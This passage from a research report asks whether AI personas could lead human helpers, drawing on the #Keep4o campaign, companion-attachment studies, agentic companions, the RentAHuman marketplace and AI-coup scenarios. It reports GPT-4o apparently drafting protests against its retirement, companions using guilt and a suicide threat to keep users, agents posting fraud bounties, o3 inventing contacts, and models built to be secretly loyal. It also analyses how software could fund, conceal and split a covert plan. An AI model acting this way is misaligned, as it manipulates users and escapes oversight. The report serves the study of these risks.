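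Some of their claims went well beyond the evidence. They said in the press release that Lai's study had established "neurological" bereavement, and that a user whose agency was violated was twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai had analysed the wording of posts and compared them, without studying users' brains or behaviour. Only people who cared enough about GPT-4o answered the survey, so it is a poor guide to the average user.

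OpenAI retired the model on schedule. In May the #Keep4o Community (2026) published a case file with 645 survey responses. The group said the researchers had prepared the file for the justice departments of California and Delaware. It now proposed that subscribers pay extra for GPT-4o, with a daily limit on use, and complained that OpenAI had never replied.

The campaign was still going in October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. A long-standing supporter had just proposed that OpenAI release the weights of retired models but keep its training data and methods private, which he compared to sharing a dish without the recipe. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reported that this access would end in January 2027.

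Users have campaigned for 14 months, with volunteers who gather testimony, run surveys, write to officials and draft proposals. They succeeded once, within days, but have not succeeded since.

### What people organised and what the model wrote

GPT-4o wrote some of the campaign's text. In August 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" described receiving private messages asking for the model's return. The employee wrote that "many of the messages are clearly written by 4o" and called this hair-raising (post reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

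The remark is believable, since people who work on a model learn its style. But roon gave no count and was not a neutral observer. Campaigners later accused him of posting that he hoped GPT-4o would die soon. Lai's study can't provide a count either, because it kept posts from automated accounts and did not try to identify chatbot-written text.

GPT-4o may also have written a message without suggesting it. Someone who uses a chatbot for every letter would naturally use it for a letter of complaint. The idea would then be the user's, and the model would supply the wording, as a secretary might. Alternatively, the user might have mentioned the shutdown, received a reply suggesting a protest to OpenAI, and sent the chatbot's draft. The message roon received could be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would need the preceding conversation, to see who first proposed writing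 to the company.

Lopez's article for CivAI suggests that GPT-4o's success in August may not have been luck, and that future models will learn that such a campaign works. The second claim is plausible, because later models train on text that describes the episode. Her evidence for the first is roon's remark and the timing, but a simpler explanation for the timing is that OpenAI took away something many people used every day, all at once and without notice. Users of ordinary products protest in the same way. In November 2026, for example, the Change.org petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asked OpenAI to keep an older voice feature, on practical and accessibility grounds.

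In its press release, the #keep4o movement alleges that, after the January announcement, OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as positive and safe. If that is true, the model was under instructions to reassure its users while they were organising a mass cancellation, which counts against the idea that it led the second campaign. Users may have had older conversations in mind, or found ways round the instruction, but they evidently did not need the model's encouragement.

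Many campaigners probably believed they were rescuing a companion that wanted to survive. In this report's terms, they were acting on an anticipated wish. Their campaign differed from the competition Kershaw described because GPT-4o could not promote anyone or track who had done the most. GPT-4o also did not need to coordinate them, because OpenAI did so by accident when it announced one date for everyone, much as the organisers of a rally had done for QAnon's followers in January 2021.

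### Organisations run for one persona

In a few cases, one person or a small group has built a more formal arrangement around a chatbot. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, created Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own account on X. A commenter on Lopez's essay listed it among the forerunners of the Spiral personas. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and traders then started a cryptocurrency craze based on its jokes. Press reports at the time described Ayrey as approving its posts and looking after its money.

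The United Foundation of AI Rights has listed several chatbots among its leaders. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded it with a ChatGPT persona called Maya. Press coverage in 2025 described conversations in which Maya seemed to encourage the foundation's creation and helped choose its name.

A person has to open such an organisation's bank account, register its website and answer for what it does, whatever titles it gives a chatbot. The same person usually decides what to ask the chatbot and which replies to act on. Sheela had a similar advantage when she took her tape recorder to Rajneesh, but a persona's keeper has more control because he or she can reword the question, edit the saved instructions or ask again until a suitable reply appears. The persona may still influence the result a great deal if the keeper sincerely follows the chatbot's proposals. But outsiders can't tell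 whether the keeper is deferring to the chatbot or using it as a mouthpiece unless they can see the full conversations.

Truth Terminal also shows that a persona with a large audience can move money without devoted followers. People who bought the tokens were mostly hoping to make a profit. They may have enjoyed the chatbot's posts without feeling any loyalty to it.

### Whether several users have carried out one persona's plan

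To show that several users had carried out a persona's plan, an investigator would need chatbot text that laid out the plan before they acted, and evidence that at least two people each carried out part of it. The evidence would be stronger if they also reported back to the same persona and received further instructions.

No case here meets that standard. The coded exchange contains a plan with roles and a schedule, but nobody is known to have joined it. In #Keep4o, many people did different jobs, but they followed plans that other users had published under their own names or pseudonyms. In the Truth Terminal case, Ayrey was the intermediary between one persona and thousands of interested strangers.

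Lopez could have missed a successful group because she read mostly public posts, and people working together for one persona might well have moved to a private server. Outsiders would have difficulty finding such a group until a member left and talked about it, as Meisner did, or until the group did something the police noticed.

The nearest thing to joint action is the coded exchange. Two people, each attached to a different persona, cooperated long enough to carry a recruitment plan back and forth. If Lopez is right, they had not read it.

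## Whether a few devoted users could supply the missing organisation

No known group of users has carried out one persona's plan. This may be because too few people are devoted enough, or because devoted people have no good way to work together. Usage statistics, surveys and interviews can help distinguish these explanations, but most measure how attached people feel rather than what they would do.

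### How many users are attached

In the broadest estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Signs included an exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

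The true number could be higher or lower. OpenAI warned that a detector that catches a useful share of rare conversations will also raise some false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 users in a million are really attached, and that a detector finds 900 of them but also flags one in 1,500 of everybody else. It would flag about 1,570 people, close to OpenAI's rate, but more than 40% of them wrongly. On the other hand, a user who loves a companion and is also happily married may not meet OpenAI's definition, but might do just as much for the companion.

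*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. The study was mainly about disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their own values. A Claude model also rated each conversation for attachment. A moderate rating meant that the chatbot was taking the place of a human relationship, and a severe one meant that the user's identity had become bound up with it, as in "I don't know who I am without you".

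Anthropic reported severe attachment in about one conversation in 1,200 and severe dependence in one in 2,500. In one conversation in 3,900, the user treated the chatbot as an extreme authority, for example by calling it "Master".

These are shares of conversations, not of people. Suppose 1,200 users have ten conversations each. At a rate of one in 1,200, ten of their 12,000 conversations would show severe attachment. If one user had all ten, one user in 1,200 would be severely attached, but if ten users had one each, it would be one in 120. Signs of attachment can be very concentrated. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, found 27 expressions of distress about attachment, all in two transcripts that made up 2.8% of the sample.

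Studies of narrower groups usually find higher rates. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with a companion from 248,830 posts on seven Reddit forums. Where the chatbot played a romantic partner, 15% of the descriptions suggested strong attachment, which the researchers defined by escalating use. People who post about a chatbot partner are not typical users.

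| Source | What it measured | Counted out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Heightened attachment | Weekly ChatGPT users | 1 in 670 |
| OpenAI | Heightened attachment | ChatGPT messages | 1 in 3,300 |
| Anthropic | Severe attachment | Claude conversations | 1 in 1,200 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Strong attachment | Reddit accounts of romantic AI partners | 1 in 7 |

People who use chatbots heavily also seem more attached to them. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) describes a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and their conversations had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names and talk of AI consciousness. Heavy use may deepen attachment, but people who are already lonely may also use chatbots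 more.

Questionnaires may not identify these people reliably. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI gave a median answer of only 2.5 out of 5 to the statement that they always needed chatbots to be available. None of these studies measured what attached people would be willing to do for a companion.

### What users feel they owe a companion

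Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions' messages often expressed needs, and the participants felt responsible for meeting them.

One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. A man told his companion he was tired of studying. The companion asked whether he would stop talking to her once his life improved, so he asked what was worrying her. Another woman decided to delete the app after her exams, but her companion's farewell made her hesitate. A fourth participant started calling her real boyfriend her "boy best friend" because her companion seemed less jealous when she did.

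These were small favours, and most took place inside the chat. The most extreme appeal seems to have failed. When one woman wanted to break up with a companion that had become possessive, it threatened to kill itself. The threat frightened her, but the relationship ended, and she told the researchers she was scared to try another.

Users may fear losing a companion AI more often than they feel obliged to it. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 emotionally attached users recruited on Chinese social media. Thirty-three described distress at losing access to the AI or at its loss of memory. Only 13 described complex social emotions towards it, five of whom mentioned guilt or anger. Four spoke of responding to its moods or comforting it. Ten were willing to retrain it from scratch if it became unavailable. The interviewers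 asked directly how participants would feel if their chat history disappeared, which probably raised the number who described distress.

A user can feel guilty about hurting a chatbot without believing that it is conscious. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companions, felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". Another valued a chatbot because it never asked for anything in return. For *Digital Companionship* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. They found that people could be deeply attached while denying that chatbots had sentience or rights. Such a person might see little reason to risk prison for a companion, even if they reassured it every night.

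De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, offers an explanation for the sense of duty. Psychologists distinguish the attachment system, which leads people to seek comfort when distressed, from the caregiving system, which leads them to comfort others. A companion that seems hurt when the user leaves can engage both, so leaving means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning something that appears to need help. De Freitas calls this caregiving-system capture. A celebrity can also inspire attachment but cannot plead with each fan personally.

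There is little direct evidence for this account. Most of it comes from De Freitas's earlier farewell experiments, in which guilt explained none of the results, although the participants were new to the chatbot. His account makes two predictions, which he offers for researchers to test. Pleas should work better on more attached users, and feeling responsible for an AI should partly explain why some users withdraw from other people.

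Even if De Freitas is right, caring for a companion is different from following it. People devote years to a baby or a dog but let it direct them only about its own needs. A user who feels like a carer might pay for a subscription, save the companion's memories or protest against a shutdown. Caregiving gives that user little reason to join a plot against a stranger, unless the stranger seems to threaten the companion, as Turner seemed to threaten Rajneesh.

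Users' behaviour fits this distinction. Some participants in Lee and colleagues' study said their companions had asked them to create "memory documents", records of the relationship that would help restore the companion later. Participants kept extensive records of this kind, some outside the chatbot service. This work served the companion's continuity, though the users also had their own reasons to want the records.

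### An estimate of the available helpers

The number of people available for a task is roughly the number of users multiplied by the share who are attached, the share of those who are willing, and the share of those who have the skill. The table below starts from OpenAI's 1.2 million attached users and assumes that one willing person in 100 has the necessary skill, such as running a server. It varies the share who are willing, which no study has measured.

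| Share of attached users who are willing | Willing users | Willing users with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120,000 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 12,000 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 12 |
| 0.01% | 120 | About 1 |
| 0.001% | 12 | Probably none |

The estimate ranges from enough people for a small company to nobody, and it depends much more on which row of the table is used than on an error in OpenAI's figure. If OpenAI had counted twice as many attached users as there really are, the estimates would only halve.

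Lopez's uncertain figures for Spiral personas give a rough check on how many attached users would carry out easy, legal tasks. If about 30% of 2,000 to 10,000 cases led to a project, 600 to 3,000 people took part, equal to 0.05% to 0.25% of the 1.2 million attached users. Some of the people in Lopez's cases might not have met OpenAI's definition of attachment. The rate for a dangerous or criminal task would surely be lower, since these people mostly posted text online.

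Sharma and colleagues' data suggest that attachment and action go together, though they cannot fill the gap. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, those with stronger attachment more often contained signs that the user had acted on the chatbot's output or adopted a false belief from it. Attachment may not have caused the actions, because someone who keeps following a chatbot's advice may become attached as a result. The actions mostly concerned users' own lives, such as sending former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted, ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions. The researchers did not report people running errands for Claude.

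### Why a large number of helpers is not a team

Twelve hundred people can each write a letter to OpenAI without anyone coordinating them. In #Keep4o, for example, a single announcement gave everyone the same deadline. But some tasks have parts that depend on each other. The burglary of Dodell's office required copied keys and two men who could use them on the right night. More people willing to copy keys would not have helped unless one of them knew which door the keys opened.

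Separate conversations make this kind of work difficult. The same model may well suggest similar ideas to many users, which can lead many of them to act in parallel. But users who receive the same suggestion may all do the same job and leave the next one undone.

Users' attachment to different personas is another obstacle, although it may be smaller than the Spiral cases suggest. Sharma and colleagues found that in Claude conversations with moderate or severe attachment, the vast majority of users were attached to the AI system itself, and fewer to a constructed character. Two people who love Claude have something in common to protect. But each knows it through private conversations, so if they disagree about what it wants, they have no agreed way to settle the question.

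Checking whether users have carried out a task is hard too. A chatbot usually has only the user's own account of what they did, so someone who lost their nerve can report success. Two users who meet online can't easily check each other either. The Islamic State's planners had the same problem with their recruits.

Forums could bring helpers together. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 of the most popular posts on the Reddit forum that Lee and colleagues also studied. Most of the relationships began through ordinary chatbot use rather than a search for a partner. Members comforted each other after model updates and defended AI relationships against outsiders, so attached users can support one another and argue for a shared cause.

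Recruiting for something riskier would be harder. If all 75,000 members of such a forum were attached and 0.1% were willing to help, there would be 75 willing people, and perhaps one of them would have the skill from the earlier estimate. But an open appeal would also reach about 1,000 unwilling members for every willing one, and any of them could report it. Lee and colleagues found that participants increasingly preferred private or invitation-only forums, mainly because of harassment. An appeal in a private forum would be safer but would reach fewer people.

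Members also disagree about what they are devoted to. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees described two camps, one that sees a companion as only a machine that reflects its user, and another that suspects there is something more. People who raise the second view on Reddit often receive abuse, which has driven the camps apart. Someone in the first camp has little reason to obey another member's chatbot.

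### Why a few might still be enough

The best argument that a few devoted users could be enough is that covert work has seldom needed many people. Probably no more than a dozen leaders at Rajneeshpuram fully knew about the poisonings. A persona with one capable and persistent user who could organise others would not need to unite 1.2 million people.

The people the organiser recruits need not be devoted to the same persona, or to any persona. The organiser could ask a friend for a favour, approach campaigners for AI rights, or pay somebody. The chatbot could draft the plan and the messages, while the organiser supplied the money, chose the people, checked their work and took the blame. Together they could perform all seven functions of an operational layer.

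The organiser's success would depend on *r*, the average number of further helpers each helper recruits. If *r* is less than one, a starting group of *n* people eventually grows to *n*/(1 − *r*). Twelve people would become 24 if *r* were 0.5, and 120 if it were 0.9. If *r* were one or more, the group could keep growing until it ran out of suitable people. For individual Spiral personas, *r* seems to have been close to zero, since hardly anyone else posted on the forums that their users created. The organisers of #Keep4o did better, probably because people already loved what they were being asked to save.

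Averages are also a poor guide to a group this small. Most users may treat a companion as something they can adjust, but a few defer to it, and a dozen of those few could matter more than a million users who would never act. Lee and colleagues interviewed one person who encouraged a companion to define his own identity and hesitated to control him, and another who refused to use tricks to get round a companion's restrictions because that would be like trying to hack it. Some Claude users asked the chatbot for permission to make routine decisions.

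### Whether the persona would be leading them

The main difficulty with this argument is that the organiser might be the real leader. Kershaw's theory requires the leader to have a recognisable aim, and a persona's stated aims can change with the user's question, the saved instructions or the model version. The most common aim is to continue existing and keep its memory. Users can act on that by saving documents or protesting against a shutdown, but it gives them little guidance about anything else.

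A companion also has little to reward people with besides affection. Chen and Hiniker found companions whose love seemed to depend on the user's investment in the relationship, which could influence that user a great deal. But other users can't see the affection, and one user's share doesn't reduce anyone else's, so they have no reason to compete for it as Anna, Boris and Clara competed for the seat at dinner. A user who feels neglected can also rewrite the instructions to get a warmer companion.

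Many users already do most of the leading in their relationship with a companion. The 43 people whom Lee and colleagues surveyed rated their own influence on the relationship highest, ahead of the companion's. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote a forum member whose companion "decided to propose" after five months. The member found some rings online, sent him photographs and let him choose. Sharma and colleagues looked at 539 conversations that their classifier had flagged because the user seemed to treat Claude as an authority, but in the second most common pattern, the user was in charge and had the chatbot call them by titles such as "Master".

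A chatbot can still steer a conversation without the user knowing. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month to a companion named Day, whose software gave it an undisclosed goal for each conversation. Control shifted between the participant and Day from one message to the next. Some participants felt pushed when Day kept pursuing a subject, but they could always leave. When the researchers revealed Day's strategies, some participants felt more in control, while others were disenchanted. Day's goals concerned only the conversation, so the experiment does not show that a hidden agenda could get people to act outside the conversation.

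The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was a kind of test of users' loyalty, because many companions suddenly wrote differently. Many of the people whom Lee and colleagues studied thought the company had silenced or altered the companion, and they tried to restore the old one with saved instructions or a different model. Users who were simply following their companions might have accepted the new style as the companion's own. A disciple who thought somebody had drugged the leader might react the same way as the users in the study, but these users could decide for themselves which version was the real companion and then rebuild it.

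A persona also usually cannot denounce its keeper in public the way Rajneesh denounced Sheela. A few devoted users could supply an organisation, but on present evidence it would probably serve their idea of what the persona wanted, and nobody would be in a position to correct them.

### What would decide the question

An investigator who found such a group could tell whether its members were following the persona or the organiser by looking at a moment when the persona's text and the organiser's wishes conflicted. For example, a model update might lead the persona to tell everyone to stop. Members who stopped although the organiser wanted to continue were following the persona, while members who carried on after the organiser rewrote the persona's instructions were following the organiser. If the organiser left, the investigator could also see how much the group depended on its few devoted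 members. The dependence would be low if someone else could take over using only the persona's text, and high if the work ended.

Researchers could study the same question with a harmless task, such as running a small charity appeal. They could recruit people fond of the same chatbot character and put them in groups of three, with one person writing the appeal, one designing a web page and one contacting donors. In some groups, the character would assign the jobs in separate conversations. In others, a human volunteer who was also attached to the character would assign them on its behalf. A third set of groups would have a human organiser and no character.

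If the groups with only the character finished about as often as the others, this kind of work would not need a devoted organiser. If they usually failed while both sets of groups with a human organiser succeeded, the organiser would matter and the character might add nothing. Comparing the groups whose organiser spoke for the character with those whose organiser did not would show what the character contributed.

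## AI systems that act or hire people without needing devotion

A persona with no devoted organiser could still get things done if its software could act on its own or pay someone else to act. Researchers have looked for these abilities in the code of companion programs and in a marketplace where software can post jobs. AI agents have also recruited volunteers in public trials.

### What agentic companions can do

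Agentic companions rely on a timer that wakes the model, files that carry memory between sessions, and tools such as email. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected twelve open-source projects: four companions, four assistants, one project meant to be both, and three components that supply memory or timers to other programs. They compared what each project stored, did in the background, sent unprompted, and could do outside the conversation.

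The companions and assistants use largely the same mechanisms for different purposes. GAIA, an assistant, instructs its model to record what the user has stated and omit the assistant's own claims. Miru, a companion, stores the model's impressions of the user, including how the user reacted to earlier messages. If the user is away for an afternoon, the assistant Sentient may remove duplicate records, while the companion program pulse prompts its model to choose between exploring, creating something, contacting the user or resting. Even if the model chooses to rest, pulse saves a note about the quiet afternoon and includes it in later prompts.

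In each case, code triggers the model, and the model chooses what to do. The timer in pulse goes off whether or not the model has anything to do. This leaves the model even more freedom than an open-ended order, which specifies a result. The model has to get its aim from the persona's instructions and the stored history with the user.

A program can enforce a limit on its model in code or only state it in the prompt. Miru's code checks whether the user has just been active and can block a message the model proposes. GAIA's prompt includes an instruction not to repeat an offer the user has declined, but no code enforces it. dylan-heartbeat sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model outputs a special marker for doing nothing. A user can't tell from the conversation which arrangement a program uses. The difference would matter more for a spending limit, because a model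 could overspend if the limit were only in its prompt.

Feng and her colleagues read the code without running it, so they know what the programs allow but not how they behave. They also had no access to the code of commercial companions.

They then interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, six of whom had no previous programming experience. Nine said their companion could act on files, devices or online services. One companion orders takeaway meals and asks for confirmation before paying. After a scheduled wake-up, another looked up a school that its user had once said she regretted not attending. She had set the timer, but said that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment".

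Feng and colleagues warn that people may come to treat such outcomes as the agent's own decisions, although developers and users helped produce them. People could then blame the software instead of those who configured it, much as a lieutenant shields a leader by taking the blame.

Some of these companions' actions reached outsiders. One disclosed its user's occupation in a forum post. Another had an email account for writing to pen pals, which its user set up partly so she would not have to read the letters. One woman deleted much of her companion's instructions at its "strong suggestion". But users could also take abilities away. One restricted her companion to reading files after it altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection.

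These companions still depended on a devoted user for a computer, accounts and money. Tools may reduce the number of people a companion needs to one, but that person can switch it off. Tools may also strengthen devotion. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues, 2025) suggests that users may feel closer to a companion that can act in the world, for example by buying them gifts.

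### Hiring strangers

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets software hire people by searching for workers, posting jobs ("bounties") and arranging payment. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 bounties that were publicly visible on 20 February, about two weeks after the launch.

Of these bounties, 204 came through the ordinary website, 52 through a programming interface and 47 through a connection designed for AI models. The last two channels account for 32.7%. The share that AI agents decided to post could be lower, because people can use those channels too, or higher, because a program operating a web browser would have counted as a website user. Some accounts behaved like software, including one that posted 20 bounties, typically less than half a minute apart.

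The jobs included photographing a glacier, designing a body for a robot, and meeting a man in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. The median price was $25 per worker. The two researchers classified every bounty independently and found six kinds of abuse: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social media manipulation, bypassing login checks, and referral fraud. One bounty offered $60 an hour to attend job interviews and daily meetings under another person's profile.

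The study's count of abuse is unreliable. The six categories add up to 35 bounties, but a later test in the same study refers to 51 cases. The largest category is reconnaissance, with 12 bounties, and seven of those came from a system that asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The researchers also labelled the Pepsi delivery security-relevant, although the errand itself was harmless. The count therefore measures partly harm and partly what the marketplace makes possible.

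RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers, but few of them seem to have been hired. The 303 bounties offered 12,049 places, since one bounty can seek hundreds of workers. Requesters had filled 295 of these places (about 2.4%) according to the study's text, but 0.8% (about 100) according to one of its tables. That is one filled place for every 1,800 to 5,600 registered workers.

Even these figures do not measure the work done, because a filled place does not prove that anyone finished the job, and some people worked without being hired. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a bounty required and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. There was no shortage of willing workers, who submitted at least 29,953 applications.

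*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, cautions against generalising about how common abuse is until other researchers have repeated these measurements on other platforms and at other times. More than half of the bounties dated from RentAHuman's first days, when curiosity and publicity probably prompted many of them.

### Public trials with volunteers

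AI Village is a public experiment in which several AI models work together on a shared goal. In May 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They made the sign-up form and the website and recruited a host. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, 23 people came to the event in San Francisco on 18 June. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reports that about 25 people came and that the work took 33 days.

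The agents needed human help to choose a place. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* explains that OpenAI's o3 model, whose main task was to find a venue, made up a budget, a phone and a list of contacts. Other agents tended to save these inventions to memory as facts. By day 20, the human organisers had told the agents to stop looking for a venue and choose a park. Later, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people.

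Those models are a poor guide to what current agents can do. But any agent that has to rely on messages can have trouble checking whether something is true, as the Islamic State's planners did with their recruits.

In a later project, the agents recruited volunteers to clean up parks. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports 13 sign-ups, after the agents corrected address errors that would have sent people to the wrong park. The first documented cleanup was by an outside volunteer who read the agents' articles and cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative. An AI model wrote AI Digest's summary of the project, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes.

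Nothing in these accounts suggests that the volunteers were devoted to the agents. Novelty and a good cause seem to have been enough to motivate them, but novelty wears off, and few people volunteer for something they would have to hide.

### What payment can replace

No study cited here compares paid helpers with devoted ones on the same task, but the cases suggest some differences.

Paid strangers keep a secret mainly because they don't know it. RentAHuman's workers saw only the description of their own job, and the site's data listed the poster as "human" for 300 of the 303 bounties, including all those that came through the programming interface or the AI connection. A worker who becomes suspicious, though, has little reason to stay silent and can hand over the listing and the messages. A devoted follower may protect the organisation even when he knows what he has done, as Wolfe did,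 but he can reveal far more if he changes his mind, as Meisner did.

Employees usually stay loyal only as long as they are paid. That can be an advantage, because a hired driver is unlikely to feel betrayed when the job ends. But an AI agent that needs the same person for months would have to keep paying, and anyone could offer that person more.

Paid workers also take less initiative than devoted followers. The library bounties specified whom to phone, what to ask and where to send the answer, because the worker didn't know what the answers were for. A follower who shares the leader's aim can improvise when something goes wrong, as Wolfe did when he noticed the keys on a secretary's desk. The Philadelphia volunteer also did more than anyone had asked.

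Some people will break rules for money. A bounty for creating email and phone accounts attracted 87 applications, and one for help with login codes attracted 79. But applicants may not have realised anything was wrong, or might have refused if they had learned more. In the die and tax experiments described earlier, most paid human agents did not fully comply with instructions to cheat. Devotion doesn't guarantee compliance either, since several of Sheela's closest subordinates objected to murder.

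Dividing a plan among strangers creates a trade-off between reliability and secrecy. Suppose a plan has ten jobs and each worker does theirs properly nine times in ten. All ten jobs will succeed only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Hiring two workers for each job raises this to about 90%, because a job then fails only if both workers do. But it also doubles the number of people who might go to the police. If each worker has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does rises from 18% to 33%. A devoted follower might do all ten jobs alone, but would then know the whole plan.

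The table shows how an agent might cover the seven functions of an operational layer without devoted people.

| Function | What software could do | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the wish | Derive an aim from the persona and stored history | Nobody, though the aim may change with the instructions |
| Planning | Draft a plan and divide it into jobs | Reliable information about places and people |
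| Recruiting and assigning | Post jobs and write to applicants | Workers who turn up |
| Money and equipment | Spend from an account it can use | A person or company to open and fund the account |
| Keeping secrets | Give each worker only one job | Silence from workers who become suspicious |
| Reporting results | Collect messages and photographs | Some way to detect false reports |
| Shielding the leader | Hide who or what is behind a job | Control over records held by the website, the bank and the AI company |

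Funding is the hardest function to supply without a willing person, but Andreessen's gift to Truth Terminal suggests that the person does not have to be devoted.

### Who answers when an agent directs unwitting people

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an AI agent could organise a crime through hired workers and leave nobody for the courts to punish. He writes mainly about UK law, where most serious crimes require both an act and a guilty state of mind. The worker may do the act without knowing what it is for. The user may have asked for something lawful, such as making money, and the developer may not have foreseen the crime. The agent is not a legal person, so a court cannot convict it.

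English law already deals with people who commit crimes through others who don't know what they are doing. In an old case that Krook cites, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She did not know about the poison and passed the apple to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife, whom lawyers would call an innocent agent, was not. By the same reasoning, a user who tells software to arrange a crime through unwitting workers is as guilty as if he had committed it himself.

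Krook sets out five scenarios: an agent that goes beyond a lawful request, a user who wants a crime committed, an unidentified user, a group of users, and a network of agents. For each scenario, he asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker would each be liable, which gives 20 outcomes. He finds clear liability in one, possible liability in ten and none in nine.

This count overstates the gap. Five of the nine outcomes without liability concern the agent itself, which no court could convict in any scenario, and victims don't need all four parties to be guilty. The unidentified user is mostly a problem of evidence, since a person can be guilty even if the police never find them. The hardest scenario is the one where the agent goes beyond a lawful request and hires workers who suspect nothing.

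On other points, Krook relies on law that has changed. He cites a 1985 ruling under which a person who foresaw that an accomplice might commit a worse crime could be guilty of it too. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016 and now treats foresight only as evidence of intention. This widens the gap in liability when an agent commits a worse crime than its user wanted. Krook also says that helpers are generally immune if the user abandons the crime, unless they encouraged it. But the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to intentionally help with a crime even if nobody commits it, so a worker who knew the plan could still be guilty.

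Conspiracy law may have a more serious gap. A conspiracy requires at least two people who agree to commit a crime. Software is not a person, and unwitting workers have not agreed to any crime, so a user who acts through an AI agent and ten unwitting workers has not formed a conspiracy. This matters most when the crime never happens. Nobody attacked Turner, but prosecutors could still convict the plotters of conspiring to murder him. They would need another charge against a lone user whose agent had done the planning, such as attempted murder, which requires more than planning. If one worker learned the purpose and agreed to continue, that worker and the user would be conspirators.

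Agency law makes a principal responsible for what an agent does with the principal's authority, and it helps mainly with civil claims. A program cannot legally be an agent, but a company can still be responsible for what its program tells people. Gabriel and colleagues cite a 2024 ruling that Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had wrongly promised. A victim might therefore win compensation from whoever deployed an AI agent even if nobody had committed a crime, but in a negligence case would have to show that the harm was foreseeable.

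Krook proposes holding users and workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, so prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind. He would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. For developers, he suggests an Australian approach that infers a company's intentions from its systems and policies, so courts would not have to search for a "directing mind", as the Toronto court did. He rejects punishing the AI agent because a user could start another copy.

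Strict liability for workers seems the least fair of these proposals, because somebody who earns $10 by phoning a library is much less likely to discover the purpose of the call than the company that runs the marketplace. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that an agent should not be allowed to do anything that would be illegal for its user. That is a sensible minimum, but a crime can consist of jobs that are legal on their own. The review of AI agents mentioned earlier therefore recommends that marketplaces consider how jobs might fit together, though this would be difficult if an agent spread them across several websites.

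### Replacing subordinates who might refuse

Other researchers have asked what would happen if a human leader replaced lieutenants with AI systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, note that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse or expose an order. Soldiers have often refused to support coups. If AI systems could do the same jobs and obeyed only one person, that person would no longer need to persuade anyone. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on AI systems that companies use internally, argues that a coup that once needed many conspirators might need only a small group.

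Davidson and colleagues describe several ways AI systems could become loyal to one leader. A government in a hurry might buy military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. The head of an AI company might have its systems build successors that are secretly loyal to him, which the army could later adopt. The argument assumes that AI outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design, and that armies and governments have come to rely on it. The researchers expect pressure to make such systems follow the law, so they do not think loyalty to one leader would be the default.

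Sheela's difficulties illustrate the argument on a small scale. Obedient software would not have objected to killing, so she would not have needed the tape of Rajneesh. Prosecutors would not have had Avalos's testimony, though they might have had detailed logs. But Sheela would still have chosen the aim. The coup argument is about people who want power, and it does not show that a companion AI would want anything.

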